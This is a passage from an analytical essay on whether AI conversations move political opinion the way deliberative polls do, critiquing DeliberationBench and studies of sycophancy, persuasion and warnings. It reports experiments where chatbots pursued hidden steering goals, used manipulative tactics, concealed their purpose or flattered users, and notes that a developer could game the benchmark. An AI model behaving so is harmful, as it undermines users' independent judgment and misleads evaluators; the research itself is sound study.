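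Negative numbers mean that the average change was in the opposite direction. The only distortion that occurred in more than half the cases was a slight tendency for members to become more alike. Individual opinions moved by an average of 0.20 on the same scale, and group averages by 0.09, so people's refusal to change their minds does not explain why distortion was limited.

This is good evidence against a general drift to extremes, or towards the opinions of privileged members, in deliberative polls, but it is little evidence about discussion elsewhere. Luskin and colleagues accept that everyday political talk probably has these effects, and that other organised forums sometimes do, particularly if members must agree on a decision. *Deliberative Distortions?* is also partly a defence of the method by people who helped develop it, including Fishkin, so work by other teams is valuable. In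 *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019) developed a statistical method for measuring persuasion within small groups and applied it to a large randomised deliberation.

Averages near zero can't rule out every distortion, though. Suppose a slanted briefing moves every group to the left by the same amount. Groups that started on the left become more extreme and groups that started on the right become more moderate. With equal numbers of each, the average movement towards the nearer extreme is zero, even though the briefing has misled everyone. Luskin and colleagues' test can detect harmful influence within groups but would miss influence that reaches all of them.

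### Who chooses what people read?

For *America in One Room*, the organisers took most topics from a survey about what the public wanted the presidential candidates to discuss. The proposals came from candidates of both parties and other policymakers. A nonpartisan committee and experts with opposing views vetted the briefing, which was meant to give the strongest evidence-based arguments on each side. Groups could also send questions to neutral fact-checkers during the weekend.

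Even with these sensible precautions, somebody has to decide which arguments are the strongest. A committee of Democrats and Republicans may leave out an objection that neither party makes. It may also give two arguments equal space even if one has much better evidence. After deliberating, Democrats turned against some expensive proposals partly because they worried about the national debt. If the briefing had said less about cost and more about child poverty, the savings bond for newborns might have lost less support.

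More than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. This is evidence against obvious pressure, but people often can't detect a subtler slant. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, participants rated an AI that promoted a conspiracy theory and one that argued against it as about equally unbiased.

Researchers could measure the influence of the briefing by having two committees, each with members from both parties, write separate documents on the same proposals. The organisers could then give each document to a random half of the groups. The size of the difference between the two halves' conclusions would show how much the "considered" view depended on who had written the material.

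### An ideal endpoint, not a forecast

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that a deliberative poll leaves out nearly everyone it is supposed to represent. If deliberation changes participants' opinions a great deal, many citizens who weren't there will disagree with the result and have no reason to feel represented by it. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* answers that the result represents what the whole public would think under good conditions, but accepts that most people will never consider an issue under such conditions unless someone arranges them.

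The result is therefore conditional, in part on people choosing to attend. In New Haven, the organisers interviewed 1,032 people, and 133 came. The attendees were fairly similar to those who stayed away, but had somewhat more education and lived closer to the event. However, they had chosen to spend a weekend on local policy for $200, and nobody knows whether the other 899 would have changed their minds in the same way.

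Even those who attend may have more than one idealised endpoint, because a longer event or a different panel of experts might lead them to different views. They may also disagree in a way that leaves the public with no clear preference. Suppose a third of people rank three policies in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so each policy would lose a majority vote to another.

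Deliberation seems to make such deadlocks less likely. They can't occur if the options can be put in one order, such as from least to most sharing, so that everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. On tax sharing, Farrar and colleagues found that the share of people whose rankings fitted the best-matching order rose from 52% to 80%. Participants might have worked out the order themselves or picked it up from the briefing and the experts. Either way, a majority view is more meaningful when people see the choice in similar terms.

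A deliberative poll is itself an intervention, so using its result as the endpoint means choosing an idealised baseline. During *America in One Room*, Republican support for DACA, a programme that protects people brought to the US illegally as children, rose from 36% to 61%. If an AI conversation produced the same lasting increase among similar Republicans, it would have sped the group towards its deliberative endpoint. But if the group's support would otherwise have stayed at 36%, the conversation would also have redirected many members from the views they would have held in ordinary life.

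## Do AI conversations move opinion the way deliberation does?

Hewitt and colleagues used many proposals to test whether AI conversations move opinion in the same direction as deliberation. Their benchmark, DeliberationBench, compares opinion changes after AI conversations with those in earlier deliberative polls that asked the same questions.

### The experiment

The 65 proposals come from four polls by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and fall into 12 topics.

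| Deliberative poll | American participants | Topics | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| *America in One Room* (2019) | 523 | Taxes; government benefits | 9 |
| *Climate and Energy* (2021) | 962 | Emission targets; alternative energy | 12 |
| *Democratic Reform* (2022) | 582 | Ranked choice voting; ease of voting | 8 |
| *Meta Community Forum* (2023) | 393 | Six topics on how AI chatbots should behave | 36 |

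The proposals range from paying every adult $1,000 a month to letting chatbots tell jokes that some people find offensive. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration and some other issues because the relevant facts had changed since the polls, so the benchmark omits some of the largest shifts from *America in One Room*.

The experiment had 4,088 American participants. Each rated the proposals in one randomly chosen topic on a scale from 0 to 10, chatted with an AI, and rated them again. The AI was GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The researchers suggested to three-quarters of participants that they treat the AI as a discussion partner on the topic. In these conversations, which lasted ten minutes on average, the AI's only instruction was to keep its name and maker secret.

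The other quarter talked with an AI about travel. Half the topics concern chatbots, and talking with one about any subject might change people's opinions of them. The travel group would show that change too.

### Similar directions, different spread

Hewitt and colleagues calculated the average change in opinion on each proposal after the AI conversations. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain it after the AI conversations, on US politics (*p* = 0.02) and on AI policy (*p* = 0.01). The travel group showed no significant association on either topic (*p* = 0.46 and 0.26). The match with the polls also held within each party and among people with similar starting views.

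The AI conversations did not bring people closer together, though.

| Change on the 0–10 scale | After deliberation | After AI conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinion (standard deviation) | −0.13 | +0.11 on US politics, +0.10 on AI policy |
| Distance between the average Democrat and the average Republican | −0.31 | +0.03 |

The partisan comparison was not originally planned, and the increase of 0.03 could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.71). The wider spread is also uncertain, because it was not clearly greater than in the travel group (*p* = 0.07).

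The six models had similar effects on participants' opinions. Their effects differed significantly on only one of the 12 topics, emission targets (*p* = 0.01), and at least one of 12 tests would give a p-value that small by chance about 11% of the time. Yet participants found DeepSeek accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most of these measures. How much people like a chatbot therefore seems to be a poor guide to how it changes their opinions.

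### Judging the process instead of the direction

Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, argue for judging the process by which people change their minds. A benchmark that rewarded an AI for leaving opinions alone would penalise it for telling people something true that changed their minds. Rewarding movement towards the best policy would require people to agree on what that was. But Democrats and Republicans might both accept a deliberative poll as fair before knowing which side will gain from it.

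The argument's main assumption, stated openly, is that opinions in deliberative polls change mostly because of good influences such as new information, reflection and discussion. Luskin and colleagues' evidence on small groups partly supports this, but it doesn't rule out the influence of a slanted briefing.

Kroner Dale and colleagues warn developers not to train models to score well on the benchmark, and they don't consider a perfect correlation with the polls ideal. They are cautious partly because another random sample might have reached different conclusions after deliberating. An AI might also know something important that the briefing left out, in which case moving people the other way would be an improvement. But a correlation that was negative or near zero would be a reason to investigate.

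The warning is sensible because a company could easily cheat. It could look up where participants in each poll ended up and train its chatbot to argue for those positions with whatever arguments worked best. The chatbot would score very well even if its arguments were bad. Kroner Dale and colleagues accept that a model can move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments, and recommend using the benchmark alongside tests of whether people come to believe true things.

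They also plan to test each new model on simulated users and to run an experiment on people only if the simulation gives an unusual result. This would make frequent testing affordable. But the simulation could miss a new kind of influence that works only on people, and then they wouldn't run the experiment that might have detected it.

### How strong is the match?

Hewitt and colleagues show the correlations in charts and give the *p*-values in the text. If we treat each proposal as an independent case, those *p*-values would imply correlations of about 0.43 across the 29 proposals on US politics and 0.42 across the 36 on AI policy. Squaring these gives the share of the variation in the AI's effects that the poll results would account for, which is less than a fifth in each set.

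The proposals are not independent, however. Three are about ranked choice voting, in congressional, state and local elections. Five are about expanding solar, onshore wind, offshore wind, geothermal and hydroelectric power, and the same people rated all five after a single conversation. If that conversation made them more supportive of clean energy in general, one change of mind would count as five matches with the poll.

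If all the proposals in a topic moved together, each set would contain only six independent cases, and a correlation would have to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level. The actual number of independent cases is presumably between six and the number of proposals in the set. Hewitt and colleagues describe allowing for this clustering when they tested the spread of opinion, but not when they tested the match with the polls.

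The comparison with the travel group is also weaker than it looks. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another don't show that the groups differ. On US politics, the travel group's *p*-value of 0.46 would imply a correlation of about 0.14, positive or negative. If it was positive, the difference between correlations of 0.43 and 0.14 across 29 proposals has a *p*-value of roughly 0.25, so it could easily be due to chance.

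The travel group was also a third as large, with about 85 people per topic instead of 255. Its averages were noisier, which would weaken their correlation with the polls even if the underlying pattern were the same in both groups. A better test would be to subtract the travel group's change on each proposal from the AI group's, then correlate the difference with the polls.

Noise affects the main result too, and here it works against the researchers. Every average shift contains some chance error, in the polls as well as in the AI experiment, and the errors blur any real relationship between them. The *reliability* of a set of shifts is the share of the variation between proposals that is real. The correlation that researchers can expect to measure is

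measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the AI shifts × reliability of the poll shifts).

Suppose the true correlation is 0.7 and the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.5. The measured correlation would then be 0.7 × √(0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.38, so a strong relationship would look fairly weak. Hewitt and colleagues are therefore right that their estimates probably understate the match.

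Correcting for noise leaves the evidence just as uncertain. With 29 independent proposals, a measured correlation of 0.38 has a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.66. Dividing both ends by 0.55 gives 0.03 to 1.2, and since no correlation can exceed 1, the data would be compatible with anything from almost no match to a perfect one. More proposals on unrelated topics would narrow the range, but extra questions about wind power would hardly help.

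### Would a match show acceleration?

Suppose the match is real. An AI could still move the average in the same direction as deliberation while taking many people somewhere else. In this invented example, the two parties are the same size:

| Support for a proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Average | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 7.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| After deliberation | 7.2 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
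| After AI conversation | 7.6 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

The averages match exactly, and each party moves in the same direction as it did in the poll. But after the AI conversations, Democrats end up 0.4 points past where they ended up in the poll, and Republicans 0.4 points short. The real results resemble this example because the parties moved closer together in the polls but not after the AI conversations. So the AI seems to have sped up, at most, the part of the change that both parties shared.

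Individuals within a party can also move differently. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) checked, for every pair of participants, whether the person who was more supportive of a proposal before deliberation was still more supportive afterwards. At the 2023 *Meta Community Forum*, which covered four countries, about 66% of pairs kept their order on a typical question, compared with about 69% among people who answered the before and after surveys but didn't deliberate. Deliberators changed order more than this comparison group on 41 of the 44 questions.

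About three in ten pairs therefore swapped places without any deliberation, presumably in large part because people answer inconsistently. Deliberation added a little more swapping, which the average shift can't show. Hewitt and colleagues didn't report whether AI conversations lead to as much swapping, and even if they do, different people could be swapping places.

Deliberation and AI conversation may also move people the same way because the AI and the briefing share a slant. Both draw on published expert work, and if that work neglects an objection, both may neglect it too. An AI can have a slant even without instructions to take a side. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in Britain whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. When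 the AI had no assigned position, it still moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough" on a scale from 0 to 10.

The AI was also more persuasive when told to defend "not far enough", moving people 0.96 points towards that view, compared with 0.38 points towards "too far". Frantzi and colleagues think the difference reflects the model's own leanings, but they acknowledge that there may be fewer good arguments for "too far". The same uncertainty applies to DeliberationBench, because AI conversations and deliberation could both increase support for a proposal because they share a bias or because the case for it is strong.

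Researchers could reduce this problem by subtracting the Democrats' shift from the Republicans' shift on each proposal, once for the poll and once for the AI conversations. A slant that moved both parties equally would cancel out. If the AI still moved Republicans more than Democrats on the proposals where deliberation had done so, a shared slant would be a less likely explanation for the match. In the invented example, the difference is 0.8 points after deliberation and zero after the AI conversation.

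The polls are also getting old. Participants in the 2023 forum discussed chatbots when ChatGPT had been public for about a year at most, and a new sample might reach different conclusions. Hewitt and colleagues expect many of the questions to need fresh polls soon. Until then, an AI with more recent information could do badly on the benchmark because it is better informed. All the data come from Americans, and people in other countries may not accept this kind of deliberation as the right standard.

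Finally, nobody surveyed the AI users again. The effect of their conversations may have faded within weeks, as most of the effect on policy views did in the ten months after *America in One Room*. If so, the results could match because both measured shifts in opinion before they faded. The experiment gives some evidence that AI conversation moves average opinion toward a deliberative endpoint, but it can't show whether anyone reached that endpoint or stayed there.

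### Why didn't the AI bring people closer together?

Part of the contrast between AI and deliberation may come from asking people the same questions twice. Goyal and colleagues compared deliberators with people who answered the same surveys but didn't take part in the deliberation. They measured the spread of opinion by its variance, the square of the standard deviation.

| Typical change in variance | Deliberators | Surveys only |
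|---|---|---|
| 2022 forum, 32 countries | −4.0% | −6.8% |
| 2023 forum, four countries | −9.3% | −5.8% |

If the standard deviation of opinions on a question starts at 3 points, the 2023 figures mean that it fell by about 0.14 among deliberators and 0.09 among the others, so more than half of the narrowing would have happened without deliberation. At the 2022 forum, opinion spread out on 28 of 71 questions after deliberation, but on only 2 in the survey-only group. Deliberation therefore does not reliably bring opinions together, and the fall of 0.13 in DeliberationBench's polls probably overstates how much deliberation narrows them.

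The partisan result is harder to explain this way. When people answer inconsistently, their errors largely cancel out in each party's average, so retaking a survey should change the gap between the parties very little.

The slightly wider spread after the AI conversations could have arisen without anyone becoming more partisan. Suppose opinions start with a standard deviation of 3, and each conversation then moves a person by an amount unrelated to their starting view, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The new standard deviation is √(3² + 0.8²), or about 3.1. Hewitt and colleagues found this increase. They also found no change in the distance between the parties, which is what such scattered changes would produce. Scattered changes are plausible because each user asks different questions and hears different facts, whereas everyone in a deliberative poll gets the same briefing.

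Another explanation, which Hewitt and colleagues suggest but did not test, is that chatbots may flatter their users more than political opponents would. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. The researchers gave about 1,500 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much money to share with a stranger or what the stock market would do. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers then randomly assigned them to an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot told to help them feel confident in their leaning, or no chat.

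| | Arguments supporting the user's leaning | Gap between people leaning opposite ways, compared with no chat |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | −0.22 standard deviations |
| More flattering chatbot | 77% | −0.03, possibly chance |

The ordinary chatbot took the user's side more often than not and still brought people's choices closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann think it raised enough points people had overlooked to outweigh the flattery. Of the 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had predicted that choices would move further apart. Most of the convergence disappeared with the more flattering chatbot, so flattery matters, but the usual amount need not keep people apart.

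These were mostly economic decisions, and people may defend a political party's position more stubbornly than a guess about share prices. Participants had also stated only a direction at first, while those in Hewitt and colleagues' study had already given an exact rating they might want to stand by.

Political experiments are less encouraging. Rathje, Ye and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* that flattering chatbots made people's political attitudes more extreme and disagreeable ones made them less extreme. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, reports that the team's third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated two parts of flattery by having some chatbots supply facts on one side of the issue and others only validate or disagree with the user. The attitude changes came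 mainly from the one-sided facts, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard chatbots had no effect on attitudes in these experiments, similar to DeliberationBench's partisan result.

The voice experiment on feminism provides some further evidence that flattery isn't the whole explanation. Frantzi and colleagues classed 98% of the conversations without an assigned position as sycophantic, yet the AI moved people more if they started out disagreeing with its leaning. For two people who started five points apart, the conversation would have narrowed the gap by about 0.6 points compared with the control group. But people who already agreed had less room to move, and the AI was drawing people towards one side of the issue instead of towards each other.

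Frantzi and colleagues also found no association between sycophancy and opinion change across all the AI conversations. This is weak evidence, because few conversations were free of sycophancy. The estimated effect was −0.05 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.54 to 0.44, which is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one the AI had when it was assigned no position.

AI users also never met an opponent. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) simulated one in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*. They had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss an issue with a chatbot that claimed to belong to their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them. Talking to a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them, rather than one from their own party that did, reduced the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties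 by an average of 5.3 points, from a starting level of 47.5. It also made the parties seem closer on the issue. But none of the conversations detectably changed how extreme people's own positions were, and nearly all the other effects had disappeared by a follow-up at least four weeks later.

So adding a simulated opponent for a few minutes probably wouldn't make AI conversation work like deliberation. Real opponents may still matter, since participants knew they were talking to a chatbot and had at most four exchanges with it. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) did find that a chatbot with opposing views shifted opinions more than other chatbots, although people trusted it less.

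What other people say in deliberation seems to affect opinion. Goyal and colleagues analysed 6,232 statements from a 2021 event at American colleges and universities, rating each as opposed to the proposal (0), neutral (1) or supportive (2). When a group's average rating was one point higher, its members' opinions shifted 1.6 points further towards the proposal on a 0–10 scale. Among members who had said nothing about that proposal, the difference was 1.2 points. The analysis can't prove that the statements caused the shifts, because the briefing might have influenced both. Statements backed by examples or anecdotes were more strongly associated with opinion change, while new information made no detectable difference.

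A chatbot can supply examples too, but only to one person at a time, usually in answer to that person's questions. In a deliberative poll, a Democrat and a Republican in the same group hear the same examples. That shared experience and the much longer discussion seem at least as likely as the absence of flattery to explain why the parties converged. Researchers could test part of this explanation by having AI users read the deliberative poll's briefing before they chat. If the parties then moved closer together, the shared material would explain some of the difference between AI conversations and deliberation.

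## Do people change their minds for reasons they would stand by?

As Kroner Dale and colleagues accept, an AI can use bad arguments to move opinion in the same direction as a deliberative poll. Suppose two people talk with a chatbot about a congestion charge and then give it the same favourable rating. One has learned how much traffic fell in a city that introduced such a charge. The other now believes, wrongly, that all the neighbours support it, and doesn't want to disagree with them. If both later check what the chatbot told them, the first will probably keep the new view and the second may well drop it.

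How someone was persuaded therefore affects how we should interpret the change. If they were moved by evidence they could have found themselves and would still accept after checking, the AI may have sped them towards the view they would have reached through research or deliberation, even if it redirected them from the view they would have held in ordinary life. If they would abandon the new view once they saw how the AI had produced it, they probably would not have reached it through any process that involved careful thought.

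### Reasons and manipulation

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of persuasion. *Rational persuasion* gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. *Manipulation* exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage people's ability to decide for themselves. An AI can manipulate someone without creating a false belief, for example by playing on their guilt. But not every appeal to emotion is manipulation, since feelings can be relevant to a decision.

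Persuasion by reasons is hard to separate from manipulation in practice. A fitness coach may cite solid research on the benefits of exercise and shame a client about their body in the same session. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* when they tried to label manipulative tactics in AI replies. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI classifier's agreement with them was barely above chance, at 0.01 to 0.11. Counts of manipulative tactics by people or AI therefore deserve some suspicion.

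*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured the process and the outcome separately. Its nine experiments had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, who made choices about public policy, investments or health supplements. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. In one condition they told it to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. In another they told it not to deceive anyone. A comparison group read one-sided information cards.

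In conversations about public policy, the researchers found at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of the AI's replies when it was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not. Yet the two versions were about equally likely to change people's views. In some other cases the instruction did have an effect, leading more people to strengthen their original view about an investment and more to switch their preferred supplement.

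Belief change was less common in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more common where it maligned other people or encouraged users to distrust their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the AI may have appealed to fear when users were already resisting. Still, the experiments show that researchers can't tell from the size of an opinion change whether the AI manipulated the user or argued honestly.

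### What happens without the evidence

The best evidence that AI persuades by informing people comes from testing whether it can persuade them without counterevidence. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues compared eight versions of a conversation about conspiracy theories, with 1,297 participants. In some versions, people knew that GPT-4 aimed to change their minds, or the researchers asked them to debate it. In others, GPT-4 kept its replies short, or gave facts without otherwise trying to persuade. Belief in the conspiracy theories fell in every version except the one in which GPT-4 had to persuade people without presenting counterevidence.

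That AI could still be polite, sympathetic and fluent, and could still benefit from any authority people grant to a computer, but none of this was enough. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, the result is good evidence that the facts were necessary.

Two other findings also support this, but less strongly. Reasoning was the only tactic that statistically accounted for the change in belief, and people who felt persuaded mostly credited the AI's rational, evidence-based approach. But people don't always know why they changed their minds, and it is flattering to think good evidence was the reason. Costello also told Nautilus that the conversations worked just as well when participants thought they were talking to a person, which suggests that "people are changing their minds in response to information".

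### Champion debaters against a slower AI

Hackenburg and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about political opinions by comparing AI with skilled human debaters. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win cash prizes. Later, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their past conversations.

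| Persuader | Change in agreement compared with a neutral chat (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 13.9 |

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI wait about 92 seconds and write about 55 words, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

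The limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness. People who talked with the slower AI rated both the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale, but rated how well it understood them only about 7 points lower. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, shared values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts.

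The limits changed the length, the pace and the number of claims at once, so the experiment can't show that the claims alone made the difference. But it does make it unlikely that the AI has a rhetorical skill that champion debaters lack.

### Hearing more is not the same as learning faster

An AI that makes 37 claims in a typical 14-minute conversation makes one about every 23 seconds. People hear in one conversation what might otherwise take them an evening to find, but the AI speeds up their learning only if they reach their endpoint sooner. This rate doesn't show how many of the claims people understood, checked or remembered.

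The extra claims also bring diminishing returns. The unrestricted AI made about three times as many claims as the slower one but moved opinion only about 1.4 times as far.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim may add a little to the case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener. Either way, the listener could be learning something. But people may also treat the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. An AI that deliberately exploited this shortcut would fit El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation, even if every claim were true.

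The data can't distinguish between these explanations, but they give some reason to worry. The total number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People were also very poor at noticing errors. Whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

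If people had no time to think about the AI's claims, we might expect its effect to fade faster than a human's. Hackenburg and colleagues saw no sign of this. After five to ten months, 14% of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans'. But given the margin of error, the human figure could be anywhere from zero to about a quarter, so the comparison can't settle whether people had thought the claims through.

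### Is persuasion by evidence good news?

In *Language models are persuasive*, the cognitive scientist Tom Stafford welcomes the finding that AI persuades mainly with evidence and argument. In his view, chatbots persuade as people always have, by giving reasons rather than by using special verbal tricks, but they can reach far more people at once. Books also persuade by giving reasons, and few people regard them as manipulation machines, even though anyone can fill a book with lies. Stafford also expects people to stop trusting chatbots that prove unreliable, which would give arguments that fit the facts an advantage in the long run.

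The first part of the argument is convincing. The results of *Just the Facts* would be a relief if the alternative were that people changed their minds because a chatbot flattered them. The part about self-correction is weaker because it depends on people discovering that a chatbot has misled them. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants mostly couldn't tell, and in Jones and colleagues' puzzle experiments, people trusted an AI with a bad record less only when they saw the correct answers.

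The comparison with books also leaves out a useful safeguard. A book's readers all get the same text, so a reviewer can find the errors for all of them. A chatbot gives each user a different conversation, usually in private, and nobody else may read the claim that changed that person's mind.

Stafford considers a more pessimistic future in which political rivals compete to get their own "facts" into the models. Even without that, an AI can mislead by choosing which true claims to present, so people also need to hear what it left out.

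### Signing a petition takes something else

Information does less to explain what people do. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 British adults in total, in which AIs tried to persuade people to sign one of eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. Compared with a neutral chat, persuasive conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

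The first experiment compared an AI told to give information about the issue with AIs that followed a variety of other persuasive instructions:

| | Information about the issue | Other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on support for the petition (standard deviations) | +0.20 | +0.07 |
| Effect on signing (percentage points) | +12 | +13 |

Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, people's support rose more where they said they had learned more (a correlation of 0.87), but signing did not (−0.15). In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight strategies, including giving information about the issue, stirring emotions, helping people plan when they would act, building up from small commitments and having people imagine regretting it if they did nothing. Giving information increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. An AI that could combine all the strategies increased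 it the most, by 23.7 points.

An increase of 16 points is still large, so information clearly didn't put people off signing, but it didn't have the advantage over other strategies that it has in changing opinions. The reported correlation between effects on support and effects on signing is also almost zero (0.05 in the first experiment). With only 15 data points, though, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55, so the direct comparison of strategies is better evidence.

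A further analysis suggests why the AI's effects on opinions and signatures differ. It changed opinions mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, but increased signing mostly among those who did. Supporters don't need new reasons to sign, only a push to act on the ones they have. As with the lukewarm voters in the election experiments, the push may only have led them to act sooner. If they would never have signed otherwise, the AI redirected their behaviour without changing their opinion. They might later be glad they signed, or feel that a machine had worked on their conscience, and the number of signatures can't show which.

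### Telling people beforehand

People who change their minds for reasons they would stand by should care less that somebody wanted to persuade them. Researchers have tested this mostly by warning people of the intent to persuade before the conversation.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk with the same persuasive chatbot about one of 60 policies. Some saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, which made practically no difference to how far their opinions shifted. At least 98% of every group correctly said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI, so they learned nothing new from the label. Others saw a card that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose. This card reduced the shift in opinion by almost 7 points, or about half. People who saw it also argued back more and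 found the conversation more manipulative.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a vaguer warning on 3,208 Americans in two experiments. The warning was that AI models can be "prompted" to persuade and may emphasise one side of an issue. Participants then discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, or one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The warning reduced opinion change by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%).

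In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the AI would argue for. If people used a warning to correct for the slant of this particular AI, knowing the slant should have helped them. But the specific warning reduced opinion change by 3.5 points, barely more than the 3.2 points for the general warning. Both estimates are imprecise, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but the result looks more like general caution than a careful weighing of reasons.

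General caution makes people less responsive to good arguments as well as bad ones. Suppose that people start at 40 on some policy and would reach 50 if they were well informed. An honest AI would take them to 50, and a misleading one would take them to 30. If a warning halves every change, people who talk to the honest AI end up at 45, five points further from the informed view than they would be without the warning. People who talk to the misleading AI end up at 35, which is five points closer. We therefore can't infer from a halved effect how much of the original effect depended on bad reasons.

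*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) provides direct evidence that a warning can weaken sound corrections. The experiment included 2,144 Americans who each held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1, instructed to stay truthful, argued for the economists' view. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Their beliefs changed 28% less than those of people who saw no warning. Among people who strongly held the mistaken belief, 22% of those who saw the warning completely reversed their view, compared with 34% of those who did not.

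Those participants also trusted AI less in general afterwards. Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in trust in generative AI, so a warning that doesn't mention political parties may have less of this side effect. But people can say they trust AI as much as before and still discount everything it tells them right after the warning. Testing for this would require an AI that gives people a balanced account or corrects a false belief, and neither of Orchinik and Rand's experiments included one.

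In *Just the Facts*, by contrast, the AI still reduced conspiracy beliefs when people knew its aim. The experiment averaged at most about 160 people per version, so it could easily have missed a partial weakening of this effect. Suspicion may also weaken accurate evidence against a conspiracy theory less than it weakens a one-sided case for a policy. That would be an encouraging sign that people weigh what they hear, but testing it would require giving the same warning in both kinds of conversation.

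Smith and colleagues gave people more specific help. Their 488 American participants asked for advice from an AI that was secretly pursuing a harmful goal, such as steering someone with a question about money towards risky decisions. For about half of them, an interface called DISARM flagged the manipulative replies, highlighted the relevant words and explained the tactic. The flags came from the AI's record of which tactic it had planned, because classifiers were so unreliable. People who saw the flags moved 78% less towards the AI's goal.

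The larger reduction may mean that people can resist manipulation better when someone points it out. But everyone who saw the flags also read a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. No group received the notice while talking to an honest AI, so the interface might have made people just as suspicious of good advice.

### Asking people afterwards

A warning also changes the conversation. In the experiments by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr and by DiGiuseppe and Robison, people warned about the AI's purpose or supposed bias argued back more. The AI had different objections to answer, so these people may not have heard the same arguments as those who weren't warned.

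Asking people afterwards avoids this problem. Researchers would let the conversation run normally and record the person's new view. They would then reveal what the AI had been trying to do and which facts it had left out or got wrong, and ask the person to rate the policy again. Someone who moved from 40 to 52 and was at 51 after the disclosure would be standing by nearly all of the change, while someone who went back to 41 would be giving up nearly all of it. This test measures how much of the change people want to keep once they know how it came about, rather than how much they accept when a warning has put them on guard.

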